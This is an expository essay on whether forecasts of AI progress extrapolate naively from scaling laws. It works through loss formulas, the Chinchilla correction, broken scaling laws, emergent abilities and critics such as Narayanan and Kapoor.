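# Iterative improvement of AI systems and the charge of naive extrapolation from scaling laws

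## The forecast and the objection to it

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text and, after further training, can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks on a computer. Their developers release new versions every few months. Each is usually somewhat better than the last, and few are breakthroughs. Some forecasters expect a few more years of such releases to transform science and most paid work. Critics say these forecasters are extrapolating naively from scaling laws, by taking a curve that describes a narrow technical quantity and extending it to predict social upheaval.

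### Basic terms

Iterative improvement means a series of modest gains from one released system to the next. Researchers track it with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty, so the research organisation Epoch AI statistically combines many of them into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024, and the lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The jumps between leaders are now smaller and more frequent.

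Compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. A scaling law is a fitted formula for estimating loss from model size, the amount of training data or compute.

Extrapolation means fitting a curve to past data and using it to predict values outside the range of that data. Suppose a child measures 110 centimetres at the age of five and 140 at ten, a gain of six centimetres a year. Extending that line gives a sound prediction of about 146 centimetres at eleven, but an absurd one of 320 centimetres at forty. We can reject the second prediction because we know that bones stop lengthening after puberty, which the measurements alone don't show. A forecaster can also predict the height correctly and then wrongly infer from it how well the child will read. An extrapolation is naive when the forecaster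 has not checked what drives the curve, or whether the measured quantity supports the conclusion.

Growth often starts out exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, forming an S-curve, or sigmoid. The blogger Scott Alexander uses the example of an epidemic in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. Cases multiply until most people have caught the disease, and then growth slows because few people are left to infect. Someone who knows the size of the town can guess roughly where the curve will bend, but this is much harder to guess from the early case counts alone.

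### The forecast at its strongest

Even if no single release is dramatic, the improvements can add up to a dramatic change over several years. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He grants that the growth will flatten eventually, but he sees no compelling argument for placing the ceiling at any particular point, including just short of human ability, so he takes continued improvement as the default. One of his examples is a question that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong: if two trophies stand on a table and someone adds another, how many are there? GPT-4 answered such questions easily.

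Pinker, the psychologist to whom Alexander addresses the letter, objects to the idea of a single scale of intelligence running from animals through people to machines. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that models which do better at one kind of task tend to do better at the rest, and that uneven ability only delays the point at which the weakest skills also pass the human level. This reply is persuasive as long as the weak skills keep improving, which should be measured for each skill. It is a weaker answer to Pinker's point about experiment, since a more intelligent system may still have to wait for the result of a trial.

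Many discussions of dramatic change center on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves at an ever faster rate. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith argues that the forecast doesn't need one, because the current steady rate of improvement would by itself make AI superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years. A modest gain can also matter a great deal to a user if it crosses a threshold of usefulness. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives one example from his own work in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. He recalls that he had to correct Anthropic's coding tool so often that it gave him no clear gain in speed. With Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the first result was generally right, and he began to rely on it.

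The developers describe their own work in similar terms. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any economically valuable job as well as a person) to arrive in a sudden jump. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* now treats the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, as saying that if the exponential trend continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He concedes that the trend is not certain to continue, but points to its record of about ten years. Both companies sell these systems, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

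People often make a weaker claim alongside this one. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Ethan Mollick (2026) repeats a line from his early 2024 book, that today's AI is the worst its readers will ever use, and says it has been true at every moment since. That may be so, but it would also be true if progress were very slow. The strong forecast requires a rate of progress and a reason to expect that rate to last.

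### "AI scaling myths"

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor attacked both requirements in "AI scaling myths", an essay published in the newsletter now titled AI as Normal Technology. The newsletter's index, *At a glance*, dates the essay to June 2024 and gives its subtitle as "Scaling will run out. The question is when." GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were new at the time. OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, came out that autumn. The essay therefore comes from an earlier stage of the debate, but people still make four of its claims, and each can be true or false independently of the others.

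Scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word. Perplexity, a restatement of loss, falls predictably with scale. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure of the next word as if it had to pick among ten equally likely ones. Narayanan and Kapoor write that users care about what a model can do, not about perplexity. The psychologist Gary Marcus made the same point in 2022. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) repeats it and adds that scaling laws are "mere observations" that might stop holding, unlike the law of gravity. This is correct as a description of the formulas, but it leaves open whether abilities rise when loss falls.

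Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that larger models had so far acquired new abilities, but found no empirical regularity that would justify confidence in the next one. They also suggested why models might stop acquiring them. If models learn only tasks that appear in their training data, more data will stop helping once it adds no new tasks. They called the evidence incomplete but leaned towards this sceptical view, partly because language models of the time did poorly on tests of unfamiliar tasks. In a footnote, they allowed that abilities would become predictable if somebody found a measure that changes smoothly with scale, but they thought such a measure would be hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

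Nothing in a trendline shows when it will end. Narayanan and Kapoor point to processor clock speeds and aircraft speeds, which rose for decades and then stopped, largely, they say, because manufacturers had no commercial reason to keep increasing them. They thought AI might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. The argument is sound, but it also means that sceptics cannot use the curve to predict that a plateau is near. They end the essay by saying that AI researchers have been terrible at predicting how far each approach would go. A reader of the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied in the comments that for ten years the researchers had mostly underestimated progress.

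Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance" of scaling alone producing AGI, partly because the supply of training data is limited. YouTube holds some 150 billion minutes of video. At 150 spoken words a minute, that would come to about 22 trillion words if every minute were speech, but most of it is music, images or game footage. They put the usable amount well below the 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) that Meta had used for its model Llama 3, and expected the removal of duplicates and poor material to cut it at least tenfold again. They also did not expect models to fill the gap by writing their own training text. The Go program AlphaGo Zero had improved by playing against itself, but Go is a closed world with clear winners. They thought self-play might work for writing code but would be rare elsewhere.

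Narayanan and Kapoor also saw the market turning away from large models, and took this as a sign that developers would stop building bigger ones. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much to use as GPT-4 and was at least about as capable, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus and was better. But the same facts show capability rising while size, as far as it can be inferred from price, fell. Someone can therefore agree that scaling alone will not produce AGI and still expect steady improvement from better data, more efficient algorithms and longer reasoning when a model is used. The forecast of iterative improvement counts gains from every source, so proof that one source will run out would weaken the forecast but not refute it.

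### Three uses of "naive extrapolation"

"Naive extrapolation" is most familiar as a criticism of optimists. Narayanan and Kapoor call company heads' "AGI in 3 years" predictions naive, and they dismiss Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast as an exercise in extending trendlines. Newer critics also dispute the data. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, fits an S-curve whose bend has already passed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that extrapolated benchmark curves far overstate what AI does in real work.

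In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025) of Epoch AI turns the charge of naive extrapolation against people who judge future AI by its present abilities. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which omits programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering. Anyone who had extrapolated from that table would have missed most of what mattered by 2025.

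Erdil's main target is the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and automation would be cost-effective for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Costs on these tasks fall by about 15%, which is a productivity gain of 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is about 0.8%. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology that is like today's models, only better, but the estimate leaves out every task that present systems cannot do and later ones might.

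Erdil still considers trends the more reliable guide for tasks that AI already does passably. For other tasks, he reasons from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computation is enough with the right algorithm. He assumes that the compute needed to find that algorithm is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between what people have used so far and 10^45 operations. A thousandfold increase by 2030 then gives about a 20% chance of success, which he halves to be cautious. This method avoids anchoring on the present, but no measured series supports the assumed distribution, and Erdil himself calls such methods more speculative.

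Other researchers use "naive" neutrally, about their own work. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind Epoch's index, using the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending that trend in a straight line gives three more such gains by October 2028. Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Progress could slow if compute grows more slowly, or speed up if AI helps with AI research. They also tested the method as of September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, choosing that date because it was about the least favourable one for the method. The resulting forecast would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

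### The chain of inference

To get from larger computers to a changed world, a forecaster has to pass through several links, and each needs evidence of its own.

| Link | What has to hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to loss | Developers can obtain more compute and data, and the fitted formula keeps working | Money, chips or text run short |
| Loss to abilities | Better prediction brings new skills | Some skills never appear |
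| Abilities to task length | Models that score higher can also finish longer tasks | Errors pile up along the way |
| Task length to useful work | Test tasks resemble real ones | Real work is messier and harder to check |
| Useful work to economic change | Firms adopt the systems and reorganise around them | Adoption takes decades |
| Economic change to faster research | Revenue and AI labour speed up the search for better models | New ideas get harder to find |

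The forecast describes a feedback loop. In an essay from OpenAI, the author attributes AI progress to increasing computing power and expects future systems to increasingly drive their own development.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay was aimed mostly at the upper rows of the table, while their later work concentrates on the lower ones. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025), they call the connection between a system's properties and its impacts "tenuous". In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that there are so many bottlenecks between rising capability and its effects that the effects will take decades. By July 2026 he was describing AI's abilities in software and AI research as advancing very rapidly. He still defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance from AI that improves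 itself (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). A reader who meets the objection today should ask which link the critic disputes, because evidence about loss cannot settle a dispute about adoption.

Not every forecast uses the whole chain. Ho and colleagues extend measured benchmark scores directly, without assuming how scores depend on compute, so the complaint that scaling laws describe only word prediction does not apply to their trendline. Smith's argument does not rely on the last row. A forecast of economic upheaval, however, relies on the rows on useful work and adoption, wherever in the chain it starts.

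Uncertainty compounds across the links that a forecast uses. If six independent links each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 53%. If five are certain and the sixth has a 30% chance, the conclusion also has a 30% chance, however precisely anyone has measured the other five.

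## What scaling laws predict

Training a large model is expensive, and developers want to know roughly how good it will be before they pay for it. A scaling law gives them an estimate of its loss. The best-known version is

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Even a well-read person cannot always guess the next word of a new novel. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited text. A and B set how large these two terms are, while the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Enough parameters and text would bring both terms close to zero, but the total loss would not fall below E.

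The formula has no terms for dates, prices or abilities. To predict anything about 2030, a forecaster has to assume separately how fast N and D will grow.

### How researchers fitted the formula

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made scaling laws famous. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, who were mostly at OpenAI and included Dario Amodei, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying an input, such as the number of parameters, by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. With plenty of text, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, cut it by about 11%. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and some of the lines in the paper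 stayed straight over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Kaplan and colleagues expected the trends to end eventually. Their formulas let loss fall toward zero, but they pointed out that it must level off before then because language is partly unpredictable. They also found that two of their formulas would contradict each other at large enough scale, where the formula for compute predicted a lower loss than the formula for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of about ten, and concluded that the laws must fail at or before that point. Within about two years, DeepMind had trained its Gopher model with about 6 × 10^23 operations.

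By then developers had followed the paper's advice to spend extra compute mostly on model size. The paper recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion and MT-NLG had 530 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice was wrong. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways: finding the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, varying model size at a fixed level of compute, and fitting the five constants in the formula above. From all three, they concluded that model size and the amount of training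 text should grow in roughly equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each.

They blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step and which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. A long run halfway through its schedule has a higher loss than a run planned to end at that point, so measuring loss partway through long runs made short training look worse than it was. Many of their models were also very small. Later work, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews, adds that they did not count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers.

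Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and scored higher on nearly every test.

The rule has held up better than the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Without the original data, they recovered 240 data points from a scatter plot in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published constants fitted these points badly. They also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the original paper's other two methods agreed with that ratio.

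Two mistakes caused the trouble. The 2022 paper had rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data penalty by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants, because the team averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The early stop also explains the paper's oddly narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify. With new constants, the formula agrees with the ratio of 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also found that the original advice held up under various changes to the analysis.

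### A worked example

The 2022 constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, they give a penalty of 0.083 for size and 0.163 for text. Adding the floor, E, gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

If a developer uses ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the model needs a hundred times the compute, because compute is roughly six times the product of N and D. The penalties fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81, which lowers perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1.

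| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both inputs | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| A hundred times both inputs | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

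The two sets of constants give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, since it lies fairly close to the data. They differ more for the larger models. The hundredfold increase in compute lowers the predicted loss by 0.12 with the original constants and by 0.09 with the corrected ones. Besiroglu and colleagues also estimate the floor at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The loss that the original formula predicts for a hundred times Chinchilla's compute may therefore be unreachable at any scale.

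An error of 0.07 in a loss of 1.81 is only about 4%, which makes the forecast look very good. But correcting that error removes more than a quarter of the improvement the developer is paying for. People who call scaling laws "highly predictive" usually have the 4% figure in mind.

### Why a steady trend needs exponential growth

Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the floor of 1.69. A hundred times the compute would reduce that gap to 0.12, and another hundredfold increase would reduce it to 0.06, so each increase removes about half as much loss as the one before. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) give the general rule that halving the gap requires multiplying an input by 2^(1/α), where α is the exponent for that input. The 2022 constants imply an exponent of about 0.15 for compute, and 2^(1/0.15) is about 100.

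If a developer increases its training compute each year by the amount it uses today, it will take 99 years to reach a hundred times today's level, but if it quadruples its compute every year, it will take a little over three. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Loss has been able to fall steadily because inputs grew exponentially, so a forecaster who extends the fall also assumes that inputs will keep growing exponentially.

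Smooth progress is therefore weak evidence that progress is easy. Because the inputs have already grown exponentially for ten years, it is equally weak evidence that progress is about to stop.

### Extending the curve beyond the data

Marcus has a point when he calls scaling laws "mere observations", because we would trust an extended curve more if we knew why it has its shape. Kaplan and colleagues also wanted a theory that would explain their laws. They compared them to the ideal gas law, which physicists used before they could derive it from the motion of molecules.

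Zhao and Ren offer a partial explanation, which assumes that text contains a huge number of patterns, ranked from common to rare, and that a model learns a pattern once it has seen it. Common patterns turn up early in training, leaving a long tail of rare ones. Each further tenfold increase in text then removes the same share of the remaining error, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each time. If the pattern at rank r appears with a frequency proportional to r^(-ζ), and missing it adds an error proportional to r^(-β), the error from unseen patterns falls as the power law D^(-(β-1)/ζ), where D is the amount of text. The calculation is more complicated if a model needs to see a pattern many times or meets patterns in clumps. The explanation gives a reason for the power law but does not guarantee a particular exponent, which depends on the text.

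Even if the shape is right, a forecast becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the data, because a small error in the slope has a growing effect. Zhao and Ren illustrate this by fitting a line to small synthetic training runs and extending it. The band of plausible values widens as the line moves away from the data. Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, give a standard error of about 0.02 for each exponent. Ten times beyond the data, an error of that size changes the corresponding penalty by about 5%, and a thousand times beyond by about 15%. Zhao and Ren's band is also optimistic, because they assume that the floor is known and that the power law continues to hold. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods produce only a single best curve, with no band around it.

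Hoffmann and colleagues still provide a good example of a long extrapolation that worked. Their fixed-compute experiments went no higher than 3 × 10^21 operations, and they used the results to choose the size of Chinchilla, which took about 200 times as much compute. Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher, as predicted. But these were their only two comparable runs at that scale, and they had none at intermediate scales. They also noticed a slight bend in their data, with the slope fitted to the smallest third of the models along the best-performance line differing from the slope fitted to the largest third. They acknowledged that their projections ignored the bend.

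### When the curve bends

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for scaling curves that bend. It joins several power laws end to end, which gives a series of nearly straight segments on logarithmic axes. Each join, or "break", has three constants, which set its position, its sharpness and the change in slope. When they fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones, it was more accurate than all four simpler formulas they tested on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks.

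A flexible formula like this can fit almost any smooth curve if it has enough pieces, so a good fit proves little. The forecasts on held-out runs are more convincing. The most useful result from Caballero and colleagues shows when forecasting fails. They trained a tiny model to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples and averaging over more than a thousand runs for each size. At around 415 examples, the error began to fall much faster. They could forecast the later part of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break. With noiseless simulated data, they still needed points up to 415. Runs from before a sharp break contain almost no information about it, and the researchers say nobody has a method for forecasting past a sharp break that lies far beyond the data.

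A break in a scaling curve can make it steeper, as it did for addition, or flatter, so the possibility of a break gives optimists and sceptics alike a reason to forecast a wide range of outcomes. The loss on ordinary text has usually followed a simple power law. Sharp breaks are more common in scores on particular tasks, which is one reason for the argument about emergent abilities.

### Data, money and power

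Hoffmann's correction made text scarcer because it requires the amount of training text to grow faster with compute. For a hundred times the compute, Kaplan's advice called for about 3.5 times the text, while Hoffmann's rule calls for ten times. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 21 trillion tokens for a model with one trillion parameters and 216 trillion for one with ten trillion parameters. Both are more than Meta used for Llama 3.

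If a developer runs out of new text and D stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the data penalty stays at 0.163, which in effect raises the floor to 1.85, even for an infinitely large model. Developers can try to get around the shortage by reusing text or by having models generate new material. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to runs that mostly used each token once, so it does not apply to heavy repetition. Genewein and colleagues think that models may get past the shortage "relatively smoothly" by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. This is plausible for tasks in which a computer can check the result, but it is a different way of training, so a forecaster who relies on it cannot cite the 2022 curve as support.

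Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute available for a dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, compute grows a hundredfold in about three and a half years, while spending grows about 24-fold. If the cost of the largest training runs grew as fast as spending, a $100 million run today would be followed by a $2.4 billion run after the first hundredfold increase in compute and a run of nearly $60 billion after the second. With the 2022 constants, the two increases together would lower a loss of 1.94 to 1.75. Whether anyone pays for the second increase depends on what the first one earns, and so on later links in the chain.

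Power limits the pace of growth as well as the total, because power stations and grid connections take years to build. Developers now plan data centres on the scale of a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Genewein and colleagues take the investment in energy and in such sites as a sign that growth could continue to the end of the decade. They add that AI progress under the current approach may equally well reach its natural limits by then. Their growth rates describe the past decade and are not enough to show which will happen.

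### A law for one method and a trend over many

The discussion so far covers one way of building a model. The constants change if the architecture, the quality of the text or the training procedure changes. According to Zhao and Ren, an exponent describes the models someone measured, over the range they measured.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, show how badly a fitted curve can transfer. They fitted curves relating loss to accuracy on particular tasks in one family of models, then applied them to families with other training text, sizes and architectures. The errors were about four times as large as on new runs from the original family, even though they had supplied each model's true loss. These curves concern the step after predicting loss, but the same caution applies to curves that predict loss itself.

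The same dependence on method underlies *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), in which the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that smaller models keep overtaking larger ones, so compute has become an unreliable guide to performance. Chinchilla, which outperformed the larger Gopher, is an early case. With the 2022 constants, the formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. A model with half of Chinchilla's parameters, trained on half as much text, would have matched that with a quarter of the compute. Without extra compute, a better division between size and text therefore lowered the loss about as much as a fourfold increase in compute would have (or a little over twofold, with the corrected constants). Developers also choose small models on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for someone who wants the lowest loss from a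 fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

Hooker's point is a serious problem for anyone who predicts performance from compute alone, but much less of one for the forecast of iterative improvement, which includes gains from every source. When a newer small model beats an older large one, the method has improved, and a larger model built with the newer method would normally be better still.

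A trend over calendar time mixes gains from more compute with gains from better methods. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from spending and roughly threefold from algorithmic efficiency. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. If spending stopped growing and the other two gains continued, the combined rate would drop to 4.5-fold a year. In this calculation, progress would slow but not stop, and a hundredfold gain would take about three years instead of just under two.

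That calculation treats the factors as independent, and they may not be. Caballero and colleagues note that the methods that work best at small scale are often not the best at large scale, so researchers may need ever larger experiments to find the next improvement. A freeze in spending would then also slow the search for better algorithms.

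## From lower loss to new abilities

A developer may know that its next model will have a loss of 1.81 instead of 1.94 without knowing whether the model can do long division or find a bug in a large program. Scaling laws predict only loss, as Narayanan and Kapoor object, but abilities could still vary with loss or compute in a regular way.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered the best-known evidence against such a regularity. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, scores stay near the level of guessing and then suddenly rise. In a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about five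 times as much. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

Some techniques also work only once a model reaches a certain size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers gave no advantage below roughly 10^23 operations. These thresholds are not fixed, though, because as Wei and colleagues point out, a model with better training data may acquire the same ability with less compute.

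Results on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, should worry people who predict limits. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers thought its architecture or training method might be the cause. Chinchilla also scored no better than chance. Then Google trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about five times Chinchilla's compute, and it beat chance. This showed that the developers' explanation was wrong, though nobody had a curve that predicted PaLM's success.

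### The scoring explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
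|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first row and the second, the model's errors fall from five to two, but its score rises by only 11 points. Between the second and the third, errors fall by another one and a half, and the score rises by 49 points. On a test with 100 questions, the model in the first row would most likely score zero, so it would seem to lack the ability.

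Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models of different sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for a completely correct answer, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks and the source of many reported cases. Two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

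The jump can still be real for a user. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, even if every other digit is correct. But if the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, a forecaster who tracks it can predict the jump.

The scoring explanation does not cover every case. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks improved while accuracy was still flat, but they could not use that loss to predict when accuracy would start to rise. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the explanation on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar benchmark. They replaced accuracy with two continuous scores, the probability that a model gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities were from the truth.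 Both still improved markedly only after loss had dropped below a threshold, and before that the Brier score was no better than random guessing.

Later evidence also points to a mixed answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, attributes some of the reported jumps to scoring, but also cites sharp changes in smooth scores, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, which a smooth average would hide. Smooth scores therefore often, but not always, give forecasters early warning.

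### Predicting task scores from small models

Developers would like to predict how a large model will do on a particular task by fitting a curve to results from a few small ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often this works by checking whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple formula relating them to loss. For 18 tasks, or 39%, they did. For the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed only noise or no trend. Sudden improvements also count as irregular, so this does not mean that larger models fail at 61% of tasks.

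The result also depends on seemingly minor details. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. On a test of common-sense questions, scores followed a clean curve in one study but went up and down in the other, which had used a different number of answer choices. On a reading test called BoolQ, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss. On one question-answering task, measuring loss on program code instead of web pages reversed which of two training sets looked better.

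Poor tuning may explain part of the trouble. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied the training settings, such as the learning rate. They could not recover a reliable scaling law for loss with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but with 256 the law was accurate. Small models are very sensitive to their settings, so a researcher who tries only a few may mistake bad tuning for the absence of a scaling law.

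Hu and colleagues, whose curves transferred badly to other families of models, have a better method for predicting task scores. They trained a neural network on the records of 144 training runs. It uses a model's task scores so far and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens, while the usual S-shaped curve uses only the average loss. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted scores on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The S-shaped curve had an error of 3.56 points, even though they gave it the true future loss. A version of the network given only average loss did worse than the full one, which suggests that averaging loses useful information, since two models with the same loss can be good at predicting different things.

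This is a real improvement, but only for short extrapolations. The network learned from models with at most a billion parameters, and the largest test model had 12 billion. Predicting the rest of a run that has already started is also much easier than predicting the abilities of a model with a hundred times the compute.

Loss can be informative even when nobody can convert it into task scores. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with the same training data and the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. If so, a drop in loss is a sign that abilities have changed, but researchers still have to test the model to find out which ones.

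### What OpenAI found as its loss fell

The best evidence from a leading developer supports the same conclusion. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics and cybersecurity once their loss fell below 0.8. These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because OpenAI measured them on a snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

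Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects more to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. The sceptics agree that specific abilities can't be predicted, but they disagree with him over whether to expect any new ones at all, and the record since 2024 favours him on that point.

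He also thinks that small reductions will matter more as loss approaches its floor, according to Mint's *Explained*. If so, the drop of 0.06 in the previous section's worked example could bring more new abilities than the earlier drop of 0.12. This is plausible, because easy words account for most of the early gains and correcting the last errors may require real understanding. But three or four models, with abilities that OpenAI picked out afterwards, are not enough to establish it.

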